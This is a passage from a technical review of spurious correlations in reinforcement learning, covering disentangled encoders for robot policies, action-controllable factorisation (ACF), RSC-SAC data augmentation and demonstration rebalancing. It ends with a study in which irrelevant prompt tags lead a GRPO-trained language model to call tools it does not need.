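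For a harder test, the researchers picked 50 policies whose encoders had high reader accuracy on real images and gave them green and blue cubes. About 80% brought the finger within 5 cm, but because of how these policies were selected, that figure doesn't describe a typical policy. Some pushing policies also worked on the robot, though the paper shows only three example episodes and gives no success rate.

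### Could matching hide a real benefit?

Matching on reader accuracy is appropriate if accuracy is a common cause, the fork in a causal graph. For example, a training run that goes well could produce a code that is both more accurate and more disentangled. But the graph could also be a chain, in which disentanglement makes the factors easier to read, which makes the policy more successful. Matching would then remove the benefit the researchers were looking for.

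The choice of reader limits this problem. A network with two hidden layers can untangle a mixed code fairly well, so its accuracy depends mainly on whether the code contains the information. Decision trees split on one component at a time and have more trouble with mixed codes. So when Dittadi and colleagues tested readers on colours the readers had not seen, the link between disentanglement and accuracy was strong for trees and mild for small networks. They report that disentanglement helped the networks only when it was complete. The network then reliably learned to use the one relevant component and ignore the rest, including colour.

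The unmatched correlations were also only 0.12 for DCI and 0.21 for the mutual information gap, which suggests that any hidden benefit was small even if disentanglement fully explains them. One reason may be that reaching policies were nearly perfect in training, so a better representation could improve them only slightly. Pushing policies had more room to improve, but disentanglement did not help them either.

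A theoretical result also gives no special role to separate components. *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* includes a limit on the gap between an agent's average return in its training levels and in the full range of levels from which they came:

$$\text{gap}\;\le\;\sqrt{\frac{2D^2}{|L|}\,I(Z;L)}.$$

Here $|L|$ is the number of training levels, $D$ caps how much returns can vary, and $I(Z;L)$ is how much information the actor's code contains about which training level the actor is in. Rearranging a code into separate components without losing information leaves $I(Z;L)$ unchanged, so it does not lower the limit. The result does not cover colours outside the original range.

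### Other kinds of encoders

Träuble and colleagues tested only autoencoders. *Revisiting Disentanglement in Downstream Tasks* (Nai, Wen and colleagues, 2024) extended the question to BYOL, which trains an encoder to give similar codes to altered versions of the same image and does nothing to encourage disentanglement. The task was a visual reasoning test in which a network picks the missing picture in a three-by-three grid. *Are Disentangled Representations Helpful for Abstract Visual Reasoning?* (van Steenkiste, Schmidhuber and colleagues, 2019) had found that disentangled codes led to faster learning on the same kind of task.

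Nai and colleagues trained 360 autoencoders designed for disentanglement, 360 BYOL encoders and 7,200 reasoning networks. The best BYOL codes were far less disentangled than the best autoencoder codes, but they performed slightly better on one set of images (87.1% to 84.8% with one type of reasoning network and 88.0% to 87.0% with another) and led by more on the other set. This comparison involves no matching, so matching can't have hidden a benefit of disentanglement.

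They also repeated the matching analysis on the autoencoders, using a linear reader. The correlations between disentanglement and accuracy ranged from 0.09 to 0.28 after 1,000 training steps and were between −0.10 and 0.10 after 10,000, so disentanglement may help a little at the start of training. A linear reader cannot untangle a mixed code as well as a small network can, so this analysis could have removed more of a real benefit of disentanglement than one using a small network.

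Newer work on robots supports the value of representations from which the state of a scene is easy to read. In *Capturing Visual Environment Structure Correlates with Control Performance*, Dong, Tokmakov and colleagues (2026) compared nine pretrained encoders, most of them not autoencoders, in three simulators. They used linear models to predict the state of the scene from each encoder's output, including the positions, shapes and materials of objects. The accuracy of these predictions correlated strongly with the success of policies that learned from demonstrations, and accuracy in simulation also predicted success on a real arm. It predicted success better than earlier measures, such as how well an encoder separates objects from the background. Burns, Witzel and colleagues (2023), in *What Makes Pre-Trained Visual Representations Successful for Robust Manipulation?*, had found that this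 ability predicted robustness in one family of encoders.

Some kinds of structure may still help. *Spotlighting Task-Relevant Features* (2026) reports that representations with a separate part for each object matched or beat other representations in robot manipulation. However, the part for one object can still mix its colour with its size.

### What this means for CMID

CMID's favourable results don't contradict the robot study, because the two tested different things. CMID trains its encoder together with the policy, so its extra loss can change both what information the encoder records and how it arranges it. If CMID improves returns by making the code more accurate, it could be useful even if disentanglement has no value of its own. Dunion and colleagues could check this by training readers on the codes of CMID and SVEA.

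Freezing the encoder cannot explain every disagreement between studies, since Higgins and colleagues froze DARLA's encoders and still found a link between disentanglement and reward. But they did not ensure that the encoders they compared were equally informative. Freezing is also not always best for generalisation. Jones, Zhou and Pattinson (2025), in *Pre-trained Visual Representations Generalize Where it Matters in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested pretrained encoders on a robot arm and a simulated car. Under the most extreme visual changes, agents did best on average when training adjusted only the last quarter of the encoder's layers.

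The more important difference for spurious correlations is that colour was a shortcut in the cart task but not in the robot study. Few training episodes in the cart task contradicted the shortcut. In the robot study, the cube's colour was random and carried no information about where the finger should go, and the new colours tested an unseen-value shift.

A code that is easy to read might matter more when the useful examples are rare. Almudévar and Ortega trained classifiers on only 1,000 examples to predict a factor from a single component. Their sufficiency score was the most reliable predictor of accuracy, especially when the factors were dependent. But predicting from a single component favours disentangled codes by design, whereas a policy can combine all the components.

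No study seems to have repeated the robot experiment with a correlation shift. One could train the policies with red cubes mostly on the left of the arena and blue cubes mostly on the right, then test them with the sides swapped. It could reuse the same 240 encoders, since their disentanglement and reader accuracy are already known.

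## Separating factors by what the agent's actions change

An agent can break the correlation between two factors by taking an action that changes one but not the other. *Independently Controllable Features* (Bengio, Thomas and colleagues, 2017) proposed that an agent could discover the factors of a scene by working out what it can control. *Disentangling the independently controllable factors of variation by interacting with the world* (Thomas, Beaudoin and colleagues, 2018) paired each feature with a policy that had to change that feature while changing the others as little as possible. CMID also uses actions, but only as part of its conditioning set.

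### A lamp and a door

Suppose a camera records a room where someone opens the door and turns on the lamp every morning, then closes the door and turns off the lamp every evening. In the recording, the lamp is on exactly when the door is open. A representation can describe both with a single component, and a longer recording would not help to separate them.

Suppose an agent is in the room with the lamp off and the door closed. If it waits, a draught opens the door with probability 0.1, and a faulty switch independently turns on the lamp with probability 0.1. If it pushes the door, the door opens with probability 0.9, and the lamp still turns on independently with probability 0.1.

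| Lamp and door afterwards | Probability after waiting | Probability after pushing | Ratio, pushing to waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off, closed | 0.81 | 0.09 | 1/9 |
| Off, open | 0.09 | 0.81 | 9 |
| On, closed | 0.09 | 0.01 | 1/9 |
| On, open | 0.01 | 0.09 | 9 |

The ratio depends on the door but not the lamp. If a code has a component for each, the door component alone can account for the ratio.

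A mixed code might instead have one component for the lamp and another for whether the lamp and door match. Suppose each component adds its own term to the logarithm of the ratio. To fit the table, the logarithms for the two outcomes with an open door must total 6.34 bits, and those for the two with a closed door must total −6.34 bits. But both totals are sums of the same four terms (on, off, match and mismatch), so they must be equal, and the mixed code cannot fit the table.

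To isolate the lamp, the agent also needs an action that changes only the lamp. Pushing the door cannot rule out a code with one component for the door and another for whether the door and lamp match, because that code also fits every ratio in the table.

### How ACF uses the ratio

Rodriguez-Sanchez, Allen and Konidaris (2026), in *From Pixels to Factors*, built a method called ACF (Action-Controllable Factorization) on this comparison. They first posted the paper in October 2025. Let $T(s'\mid s,a)$ be the probability that action $a$ leads from state $s$ to state $s'$, let $a_0$ be waiting, and suppose that $a$ affects only factor $j$. Then

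$$\log\frac{T(s'\mid s,a)}{T(s'\mid s,a_0)}=\log\frac{T(s'_j\mid s,a)}{T(s'_j\mid s,a_0)},$$

because all the other factors behave as they would have done anyway and cancel out. The ratio is the same whether it is calculated from states or from images of them, so the agent can learn it without knowing the true factors. Training goes as follows.

1. The encoder turns the images before and after an action into codes $z$ and $z'$.
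2. For each component, a small network scores how plausible its new value is, given the action and the whole previous code. The sum of these scores, $\sum_i E_i(z'_i,a,z)$, acts as an unnormalised log-probability of the new code.
3. A forward loss trains the networks to pick the real next code out of a batch.
4. An inverse loss trains them to identify the action from the two codes.
5. For each action, a classifier judges whether a transition came from that action. It uses the total score for the action minus the total score for waiting, which estimates the log ratio.
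6. Another network estimates how often the agent chose each action while collecting the data. If it pushed three times as often as it waited, an open door would favour a push by 27 to 1 instead of 9 to 1, and the classifier has to allow for this.

The forward and inverse losses keep the information needed to predict what actions do, but they can still allow mixed components, which the classifiers are meant to discourage. The formula compares an action with waiting, but each classifier's negative examples come from all the other actions, so with more than two actions the ideal classifier does not learn exactly the ratio in the formula. Rodriguez-Sanchez and colleagues conjecture that using other actions as negatives helps because it pushes each classifier to rely on a different component.

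They also prove that a code must separate the controllable factors if three conditions hold. The image must reveal the full state, each factor must have an action that affects it separately and noticeably, and each learned log ratio must depend on at most one component. The two toy boats that moved with one joystick would fail the second condition, although CMID's conditioning was designed for that kind of correlation. The third condition concerns the result of training, so the theorem does not guarantee that training will find a disentangled code.

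ACF also assumes that an action's effect is visible at the next step, which is often untrue of robots with continuous controls.

### Results in four small worlds

Rodriguez-Sanchez and colleagues tested ACF on images of four simple environments. In Grid2D, a point moves around a plane. In FourRooms, the agent can also turn, so the effect of moving forward depends on which way it faces. In Taxi, a taxi carries a passenger around a five-by-five grid, and in DoorKey, the agent uses a key to open a door.

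To score a code, they matched each true factor with one component and trained a network to predict the factor from that component alone. Some factors are naturally correlated, since a passenger in the taxi is always where the taxi is. They therefore corrected the share of variance explained, $R^2$, for the share $b$ that the other true factors could already explain:

$$R^2_{\text{corr}}=\frac{\max(R^2-b,\,0)}{1-b}.$$

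If the other factors explain 60% of the variance and the component explains 80%, the score is 0.5. The table shows the average over factors and five seeds.

| Method | Grid2D | FourRooms | Taxi | DoorKey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACF | 0.996 | 0.792 | 0.635 | 0.494 |
| GCL | 0.982 | 0.151 | 0.532 | 0.402 |
| DMS | 0.632 | 0.000 | 0.215 | 0.220 |
| Markov | 0.521 | 0.081 | 0.281 | 0.128 |

GCL is an earlier contrastive method for disentanglement. DMS is based on a VAE and favours codes in which each action affects few components. The Markov method learns how actions change the code but is not designed to disentangle that code.

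ACF had the highest average in every environment, but its lead over GCL was large only in FourRooms. In Taxi and DoorKey, their 95% confidence intervals overlap. ACF also had the worst leakage of the four methods in DoorKey, with a score of 0.709 for predicting a factor from a component matched to a different factor. According to the paper's summary, ACF recovers the true controllable factors, a claim that fits the Grid2D results much better than the DoorKey results.

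An ablation in DoorKey raises doubts about how much the ratio matters. Full ACF had an uncorrected score of 0.57, compared with 0.51 without the ratio loss and 0.20 without the forward loss. The ranges for the first two scores overlap.

The researchers also froze the encoders in Taxi and trained models on the resulting codes to plan the taxi's moves. ACF's code led to higher returns than the other learned codes but lower returns than a code designed by experts.

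None of these tests changed a correlation or introduced new colours or backgrounds. The encoders in the planning test were trained on data covering the range of states and actions, which probably left few accidental correlations to learn. The paper cites TED and CMID but does not compare ACF with either.

### Why colour and size stay mixed

In DoorKey, the agent cannot change the door's position, which is random in each episode and then stays fixed. In the October 2025 preprint, Rodriguez-Sanchez and colleagues report that ACF did not identify the door's vertical coordinate. DMS partly identified factors the agent cannot change because it also uses dependencies between factors.

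The same limitation applies to an object's colour and size if the agent can't change either. Both stay the same whether the agent acts or waits, so they cancel out of every ratio. The ratios are therefore identical whether a code records colour and size in separate components or mixes them in any reversible way.

Size may still affect what an action does, as pole length does in the cart task. But each scoring network receives the whole previous code, so it can infer pole length equally well from two components that mix length with colour or from one that encodes length alone. ACF therefore may not separate colour from pole length, and CMID's ideal objective does not guarantee this separation either. If the agent could repaint the cart, colour would become controllable and ACF could isolate it.

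*Disentangling Controllable and Uncontrollable Factors of Variation by Interacting with the World* (2018), an earlier extension of Thomas and colleagues' method, reports that the original method ignored obstacles, which the agent cannot control. It adds a second network to represent them. This separates the obstacles from the object the agent controls, but provides no way to separate an obstacle's colour from its size.

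### Keeping only the relevant part

Other methods divide the code into two parts, one relevant to the task and one irrelevant, and give the policy only the relevant part. They don't try to separate the factors within that part.

Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2024), in *Focus On What Matters*, use separate encoders for the foreground and background. The foreground network also predicts a mask $M$, which determines how much of each pixel comes from the foreground image $o^+$ and how much from the background image $o^-$:

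$$\hat o=o^+\odot M+o^-\odot(1-M).$$

The symbol $\odot$ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. Two losses define what counts as relevant. One requires the foreground code to help estimate future reward, and the other requires two successive foreground codes to be enough to identify the action taken between them. A third loss keeps the mask to a chosen share of the image, between 4% and 12% depending on the task.

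Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Relevant Representation Decoupling for Visual Reinforcement Learning Generalization*, alter copies of each image by overlaying another picture or distorting the colours and textures. The relevant code must stay the same despite these changes. Combined with the irrelevant code from the original image, it must also reconstruct the encoder's full output. The relevant code could meet both requirements and still include something like the agent's shadow, so it must also predict its own next value from the action. The reinforcement learning loss makes it useful for estimating reward.

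Both methods did well when the scene looked different. With video backgrounds and no visible floor, Zhang and colleagues' agent scored 764 on the cart-and-pole task, against 599 for the next best method tested. On a robot task of putting a peg in a box, its average return over the training scene and five new ones was 234, against 116 for the next best. Wang and colleagues' method had the best result in 9 of 15 tests on control tasks with new colours or video backgrounds, and in 7 of 8 robot tests with new colours or textures.

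They did not compare their method with the older one by Zhang and colleagues. The two papers share four video-background tasks without a visible floor, and Zhang and colleagues reported higher returns on all four. On the walking task, the older method scored 814 and the newer one 444, although the two teams ran their experiments separately. All of these tests used new backgrounds, colours or textures, and none changed a correlation.

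### How a spurious feature passes as relevant

In the cart task, the carts' colour would meet most of these criteria for relevance. Colour usually identifies the cart, and the value of a push depends on the cart, so colour helps to estimate reward. It is also a clue to pole length, which helps to infer a push from the pole's movement or to predict the movement from the push. A mask cannot remove the colour because it is on the cart's own pixels. The robot masks that Pore and colleagues supplied to DEAR have the same limitation.

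Once the pole's length is known, colour gives no further information about the best push, so the conditional mutual information (CMI) between them is zero. None of these losses measures this. If the encoder measures length imperfectly, colour remains useful in training, just as the foot measurement helped to correct the height estimate.

Altering the images during training may keep colour out of the relevant code anyway. Wang and colleagues require this code to stay the same when colours are distorted, which discourages it from recording colour even when colour predicts reward. When Zhang and colleagues tested their agent on an orange walker, the foreground network reconstructed it as yellow, so its code seems to have largely ignored the new colour. But researchers must know in advance that colour should not matter. These alterations would not remove a shortcut based on position, such as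 going to the right-hand wall in CoinRun. SVEA also trains on altered images, but it still did badly on the carts when the colours were reversed.

Altering the images may also explain more of the improvement than the criteria for relevance do. In Zhang and colleagues' ablation with video backgrounds, removing the requirement that altered images give the same reward estimates reduced returns by 56% on average, while removing the action-prediction loss reduced them by 22%.

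Choosing features by controllability avoids some of these problems but can discard information the task needs. *CF-JEPA* (Byrd, Wright and Ha, 2026) splits the code into controllable and uncontrollable parts and plans with only the controllable part. When an arm had to reach for a target while coloured rectangles moved around the edge of the image, the CF-JEPA agent succeeded 48% of the time, compared with 10% and 7% for two similar methods. Without rectangles, it succeeded 61% of the time and the best method 86%. The agents had also trained with moving rectangles, and the test did not change a correlation. In CoinRun, the agent controls its own position but not the coin's, so a code that kept only controllable factors would lose the coin and keep the information needed for the shortcut.

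Using both criteria would allow the code to keep the coin. *Learning World Models with Identifiable Factorization* (2023) divides the code into four blocks according to how they relate to actions and rewards. *CausalDreamer* (Jha, Lukas and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar division in a model that predicts future video frames. On six tasks with a changed background, object or maze, its agent scored 0.307, compared with 0.246 for the original model, on a scale where random actions score 0 and an expert scores 1. These tests introduced unfamiliar scenes and did not isolate a change in correlation. The model's reward-relevant blocks learn by predicting reward, and in ordinary CoinRun levels the character's position near the wall predicts reward almost as well as the coin does, so training would do little to make the model put the coin in those blocks.

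## Removing the correlation from the training distribution

A disentangled representation leaves the correlation in the training data, so the policy still gains from using it. Another approach is to change the data until the spurious feature no longer predicts reward. Placing the coin randomly in 2% of CoinRun levels largely did this. Such changes are easy in a simulator, but Ding and colleagues point out that elsewhere people usually cannot set these variables at will, and that in a complex system it is hard to know which ones to randomise. Their method instead builds the missing combinations of variables from data the agent has already collected.

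### A decision process with a hidden cause

Ding and colleagues start from the car that sees heavy traffic by day and light traffic at night, because brightness and traffic share a hidden cause. The standard model of reinforcement learning, a Markov decision process, gives the probability of each next state from the current state and action. They add a confounder $c$, which the agent does not observe:

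$$c\sim P^c,\qquad \text{next value of }s^i\;\sim\;p_i(s,a,c).$$

Here $s^i$ is one part of the state $s$, such as brightness or traffic density, $a$ is the action, and $P^c$ is the confounder's distribution in training. The confounder can affect several parts of the state at once, which makes them correlated, but it does not affect the reward directly.

The agent cannot remove this correlation by acting differently, because the streets are busy by day no matter how the car drives. *Confounding Robust Continuous Control via Automatic Reward Shaping* (2026) deals with a different problem, in which a hidden variable influences both the actions in recorded data and their results. An agent that collects its own data can avoid that problem because it chooses the actions itself.

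Robust reinforcement learning trains a policy for the worst case in a set of possible environments. Usually the set contains all transition probabilities within some distance $\sigma$ of the training ones, $P^0$. A variant perturbs only the state the agent observes, while the environment moves on from the true state, as *Beyond L∞-Norm Sets* (2026) explains. Ding and colleagues perturb the confounder's distribution instead:

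$$\text{ordinary: }\max_\pi\min_{P\in\mathcal U^{\sigma}(P^0)}V^{\pi,P},\qquad\text{confounded: }\max_\pi\min_{P\in\mathcal U^{\sigma}(P^c)}V^{\pi,P}.$$

$V$ is the expected return, and $\mathcal U^\sigma$ is the set of distributions within distance $\sigma$. A busy road at night is far from anything in the training data. An ordinary set wide enough to include it would also include many unrealistic cases, such as cars appearing out of nowhere, and a policy that guards against all of them will be too cautious. A change in human activity produces the busy night without changing the physics.

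### Why a wider margin does not help

Ding and colleagues prove that the choice of set can matter a great deal. They state that in some problems with episodes of $T$ steps, the best policy for a changed confounder earns at least $T/8$ more in its worst case than the best ordinary robust policy, whatever margin the ordinary policy uses.

The proof uses a state of two bits that starts at (0, 0). On the first step, the confounder sets the first bit and the agent's action sets the second. The bits then stay fixed, and the agent gets a reward of 1 on every step if they match and 0 if they don't. In training the confounder is always 0, so action 0 is always right.

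An ordinary robust policy also chooses action 0. Its imagined adversary can lower the value of action 0 by diverting it to a worthless state, but action 1 already leads to a worthless state, so it never becomes the better choice. A change in the confounder can make action 1 the better choice. The best policy against that change picks its action by tossing a coin, and earns 50.5 on average over 100 steps regardless of the confounder's value. Always choosing action 0 earns 100 in training, but only 25.75 on average if the confounder is 1 in three quarters of episodes.

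The published proof has a gap. The theorem allows the confounder to be 1 with any probability up to $\sigma$, for any $\sigma$ above ½, but the proof uses a probability of ¾, which is only allowed if $\sigma$ is at least ¾. For smaller $\sigma$, the example gives a difference of $(T-1)(\sigma-\tfrac12)$, which can be close to zero. A small change fixes this: action 1 leads to a safe state that always earns slightly less than 1 per step. The ordinary robust policy still prefers action 0, because its adversary can divert both actions equally often, and the difference is now close to $\sigma(T-1)$.

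The example has less to do with spurious correlation than the paper suggests and is closer to a shift to unseen values. The first bit never varies in training, so the data contain no correlation to learn, and the agent acts before the confounder has had any effect.

### How RSC-SAC makes new combinations

Solving the confounded problem exactly would require knowing the confounder and its effects, so the practical algorithm, RSC-SAC, alters stored experience instead. It builds on soft actor-critic (SAC), a common reinforcement learning algorithm.

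1. The agent acts and stores each transition: the state, the action, the reward and the next state.
2. The program draws a batch and selects a share $\beta$ of it to alter.
3. In each selected state, it picks one part $i$ at random and copies in the value from another transition $k$ in the batch. It chooses the $k$ with the highest ratio

$$\frac{(s^i_t-s^i_k)^2}{\sum_{j\neq i}(s^j_t-s^j_k)^2},$$

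which favours states that differ in part $i$ and are otherwise similar.

4. A learned model predicts the reward and next state that would follow from the altered state and the original action. These predictions replace the stored ones.
5. SAC trains the policy on the mixture of real and altered transitions.

Suppose a robot arm has to lift a cube that is always green on the left of the table and red on the right. The state records the cube's colour (0 for green, 1 for red), its position and the gripper's height. To change the colour in the state (0, −0.30, 0.50), the program compares two candidate states by dividing the squared difference in colour by the squared distance between the other variables. The ratio is $1/0.16=6.25$ for (1, 0.10, 0.50) and $1/0.53=1.89$ for (1, 0.40, 0.30). The program copies the colour from the first candidate, which has the higher ratio. The result is a red cube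 on the left, a combination that never occurred in training.

CMID also mixes values from different transitions, but only to train its discriminator. RSC-SAC trains the policy itself on the mixed transitions, so their outcomes have to be plausible. If RSC-SAC changed a cube's colour but kept the old next state, the data could show a red cube turning green.

The model in step 4 does this. It processes each part of the state and action separately, and a learned table of zeros and ones determines which inputs can influence which predictions. A penalty on the ones removes inputs the model doesn't need. If the model learns that the cube's next position depends on its current position and the arm, but not on its colour, it can predict what happens to a red cube on the left. When Ding and colleagues left out the table, the generated data mixed the colours but no longer matched the real spread of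 cube positions.

The penalty could also remove the wrong input. If the two carts had a 100/0 split, colour and pole length would predict the cart's motion equally well. The model would need only one of them, and the data would not indicate which. If it kept colour, it would predict that a blue cart with a short pole moves like cart A, and an agent trained on the altered data would learn the shortcut. The cube task avoids this because the cube's exact position carries information that its colour does not.

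Swapping values can break real causal links too. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that this sometimes lowers performance, and leave the trade-off to future work.

### Eight tasks with reversed correlations

Ding and colleagues built four driving tasks and four robot-arm tasks. After training, they reversed each correlation or, in the Crossing and Behavior tasks, changed how the pedestrian or the other car behaved. The table shows returns after the change, scaled so that 1 is SAC's return in the training environment.

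| Task | What went together in training | SAC | Best other baseline | RSC-SAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | Daylight and heavy traffic | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| CarType | Trucks and low speed, motorcycles and high speed | 0.63 | 0.77 | 1.03 |
| Lift | Cube's colour and side of the table | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.98 |
| Wipe | Slant of a dirty patch and position of a cube | 0.16 | 0.29 | 0.85 |
| Stack | Cube and target plate on the same side | 0.26 | 0.33 | 0.77 |
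| Door | Distance of the door and height of its handle | 0.08 | 0.28 | 0.61 |
| Crossing | Pedestrians and a green light | 0.81 | 0.83 | 1.04 |
| Behavior | The other car and aggressive driving | 0.13 | 0.16 | 1.02 |

After the change, RSC-SAC averaged 0.91, compared with 0.40 for SAC. It lost little in the training environments, where it averaged about 0.98. None of the six other baselines averaged higher than SAC after the change. They included two that add random noise to states, one that trains against an adversary, and DBC, which was also a baseline for TED. Some of these comparisons are weak. For example, DBC scored 0.01 on the door task even in the training environment, so its failure after the change is not evidence about its robustness.

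These tasks are harder than the CMID ones in that the correlations seem to hold in every training episode (on Ding and colleagues' project page, the red block is "always" on the right). CMID's agents saw counterexamples in at least 1% of episodes, but RSC-SAC had to generate its own.

The method needed many generated counterexamples. With 1% of the data altered, the agent was no more robust than SAC. Altering 20% to 70% worked well, but above 80% performance fell sharply in both the training and the changed environments. Real counterexamples may be more effective than generated ones, since so few were enough in CoinRun, but the tasks are too different for a direct comparison.

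The swaps do not explain all of the improvement. On the Behavior task, RSC-SAC still scored 0.66 without its rule for perturbing the confounder, five times SAC's result. It scored 0.51 without the table of zeros and ones, and 0.41 without the whole predictive model. Ding and colleagues tried adding a penalty on the first layer's weights to SAC, like the one in the robot-finger study. This helped when one of the correlated features was irrelevant to the task, as in the first four rows of the table, but not in the other four, where the policy needs both.

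The main limitation, which Ding and colleagues acknowledge, is that they tested the method only on low-dimensional states. The agent received colour and position as separate numbers, so the program could change one without the other. An image does not encode them as separate numbers. They suggest extending the method with generative models that can disentangle, which would require solving the problem of correlated factors first.

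### Barring known spurious inputs

When the spurious inputs are known, the simplest remedy is to withhold them. Da Costa Cunha and colleagues tested this on CartPole, a task in which an agent keeps a pole balanced on a cart for up to 500 steps. They added eight inputs to the usual four physical ones. The extra inputs indicated the best push during training but were pure noise in the test. One policy received all twelve inputs, and the other received only the four physical ones.

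| Version of the task | All 12 inputs: training | All 12 inputs: test | 4 inputs: training | 4 inputs: test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard pole | 416 | 15 | 500 | 500 |
| Longer pole | 460 | 23 | 487 | 487 |
| Heavier pole | 490 | 14 | 346 | 347 |

The restricted agent, which the survey calls CausalPPO, is ordinary PPO with eight inputs removed. The survey reports that it closes 99.8–100% of the gap between training and test, but it could hardly have a gap, since none of its inputs change between the two. The researchers also decided in advance which inputs were spurious, and the agent discovered nothing about causes. The useful finding is that the other policy dropped the pole almost at once, even though it had all the information needed to balance it.

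Barring inputs can reduce reward. With the heavier pole, the restricted policy earned 144 less in training than the one with the shortcut, so it would be the worse choice if the correlation never changed. Barring also works only when the policy can do without the feature. In the Stack task, the positions of the cube and the plate are correlated, but the robot needs to know both.

### Rebalancing demonstrations

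The robot that pulled books off a shelf improved from 44% to 84% after researchers rebalanced its data. Its policy learned by imitation, copying demonstrations, so reward did not shape it directly. *CUPID* (2025), which introduced the method, reports 60 demonstrations with a lone book against a white background, 20 with a stacked book against white, and 40 with a stacked book against a dark background. So three quarters of the demonstrations against white showed a sideways pull.

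Standard imitation learning gives every demonstration equal weight. *Towards Balanced Behavior Cloning from Imbalanced Datasets* (2025) shows that robots trained this way concentrate on common behaviour and often neglect rare behaviour.

To find the harmful demonstrations, the researchers ran the trained robot 25 times and gave each run $i$ a score $R_i$ of 1 for success or −1 for failure. They then estimated each demonstration's influence on the result:

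$$\Psi(\xi)=\frac{1}{mH}\sum_{i=1}^{m}R_i\,E_i(\xi).$$

Here $m$ is the number of runs and $H$ is their length. To get $E_i(\xi)$, the researchers paired every step in demonstration $\xi$ with every step in run $i$, estimated how much training on the demonstration step made the robot's action in the run step more likely, and added up the estimates. A demonstration gets a low score if it encouraged the actions in failed runs. Most of the lowest-scoring demonstrations were sideways pulls against white, and removing them left a more balanced set.

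Successes rose from 11 in 25 trials to 21, which is too large a difference to attribute to chance, although it comes from one task. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* also reports how other ways of choosing data failed. One method trained a classifier to tell successful runs from failed ones. Failures happened when a book lay on top, so the classifier associated the stacked book with failure. Using it to filter demonstrations would remove those with a stacked book, which are the examples the robot needs.

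The method requires trial runs in which the robot fails and enough demonstrations of the rare combination to keep, but nobody has to identify the background as the problem. In reinforcement learning, the effect of rebalancing the data once might not last, because the agent's own behaviour can bring a correlation back.

Collecting new data can work even if the data doesn't include the missing combination. Xing and colleagues took the robot that had learned to associate each camera viewpoint with one instruction, and added demonstrations of a third object from both viewpoints. Success on the untrained pairings rose from 20% to 75%. Generating artificial images of the old demonstrations from the other viewpoint instead raised it to 55%. But more variety doesn't always help. In a simulated version, success on new pairings fell to zero when they increased the number of viewpoints from two to ten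 but gave each task its own.

### Changing the data or the representation

In the cart task, rebalancing the data would require someone to recognise the rare carts and make each one count 19 times as much as a common one in training. RSC-SAC would need colour and pole length as separate numbers, and a model that correctly predicts how each cart moves. Excluding colour would require knowing that colour is the problem and having a way to remove it from an image.

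CMID works from images and doesn't require anyone to identify the spurious feature or find episodes that break the correlation. It also keeps colour available in case it turns out to matter.

Disentanglement requires an encoder that actually separates correlated factors, which is hard to train and hard to verify. It also requires training data that favors a policy that relies on pole length, which a 100/0 split does not provide. The data remedies change the training data so that it favors the intended feature, and they can work with an ordinary, entangled encoder, as the CoinRun agents and the book-pulling robot show.

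None of the experiments here compare the two approaches on the same task. Ding and colleagues did not test CMID or TED, and Xing and colleagues leave changes to the model for future work. The approaches could be combined. If CMID gave colour its own component, a program could swap that component between transitions, as RSC-SAC does with colour in the cube task, or withhold it from the policy. Someone would first have to check that the component contains information about colour and none about the pole, and the saliency maps cannot establish this.

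## Language models: prompt cues that trigger tools, and biased reward models

Language models trained by reinforcement learning can also learn shortcuts. Prompts can introduce a spurious correlation, so that the model learns to take an action in response to an irrelevant tag. The reward can also introduce one, and for many tasks it comes from a second model trained on human judgements. Most of the experiments in this section change a correlation between training and test, so they resemble the two-cart test more than the tests with new colours.

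### A tag that triggers a web search

In *Spurious Tool Use*, a language model could call two tools, a web search and a Python interpreter. It trained on 500 factual questions, where searching usually helps, and 500 mathematical questions, where running code usually helps. The researchers tagged every question of one kind and none of the other, though the tag had no effect on which tool a question needed.

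The model was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model from 2024. The training algorithm, GRPO, samples several answers to each question (eight here) and makes the model more likely to produce answers like those that scored above the group's average. An answer received a reward of 1 if its final result was correct and 0 otherwise.

Three of the tags suggested searching: a line that looked like a web-index label, the bracketed word "reference", and an instruction to put the final answer in a format common in search-based systems. Three others suggested code: a notebook-cell header, the first line of a Python script, and the bracketed word "code". Each tag had its own training run.

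To measure the shortcut, the researchers gave the trained model each test question with and without the tag, and compared how often it called the tool that the question did not need:

$$\Delta = P(\text{call}\mid\text{question, tag})-P(\text{call}\mid\text{question}).$$

Only the tag differs between the two versions, so this measure isolates the tag's effect. The returns in the cart task could not isolate reliance on colour, because they also depended on general skill.

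The table shows how often models searched the web when given math problems, after training in which the factual questions carried search tags. The hard problems came from the same collection as the training questions, and the school problems from a different one.

| Tag | Hard maths: with / without tag | Gap | School maths: with / without tag | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web-index label | 22.6% / 2.7% | 19.9 | 40.1% / 0.9% | 39.2 |
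| "Reference" | 9.5% / 1.8% | 7.7 | 21.3% / 1.2% | 20.1 |
| Answer format | 23.4% / 1.7% | 21.7 | 9.5% / 0.0% | 9.5 |

Models trained on the same questions without tags had gaps of at most 1.8 points.

The code tags had almost no such effect. After training with them on the mathematical questions, the gap in Python calls on factual questions was −0.3 points for the notebook header, 0.7 for "code" and 5.2 for the script line. Little of the 5.2-point gap came from the tagged training, since the script line raised Python calls by 3.4 points in the untrained model and by 4.1 in a model trained without tags.

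### When the shortcut forms

The researchers attribute the difference between the two tools to competence, concluding that the model links a tag to a tool only if it has learned to use that tool well. During training, the model's accuracy on held-out factual questions rose from about 45% to about 75%, while its accuracy on held-out mathematical questions stayed between 45% and 50%. The way GRPO updates the model may explain this. If answers that use a search are usually right and the others usually wrong, each update makes searching more likely in prompts that contain the tag. If running code rarely changes the result, the updates do little to make Python calls more likely, with or without a tag.

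The wording of the tag also mattered. Code tags on factual questions increased needless searches by at most 3.5 points, although the model had learned to search well. Search tags on math questions increased needless Python calls by at most 2.2 points.

The evidence about wording is stronger than the evidence about competence because the wording comparison changes only the tag, while the competence comparison changes the task, the tool and the tags together. Something else about Python or mathematics could therefore explain the competence result. A better test would keep training the model until it used Python well, and then check whether the code tags had an effect.

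The researchers also varied the correlation for the answer-format tag, by changing what share of the tagged questions were factual.

| Share of tagged questions that were factual | 100% | 90% | 80% | 70% | 60% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap on hard maths | 21.7 | 12.1 | 11.7 | 0.0 | 1.4 | 2.1 |
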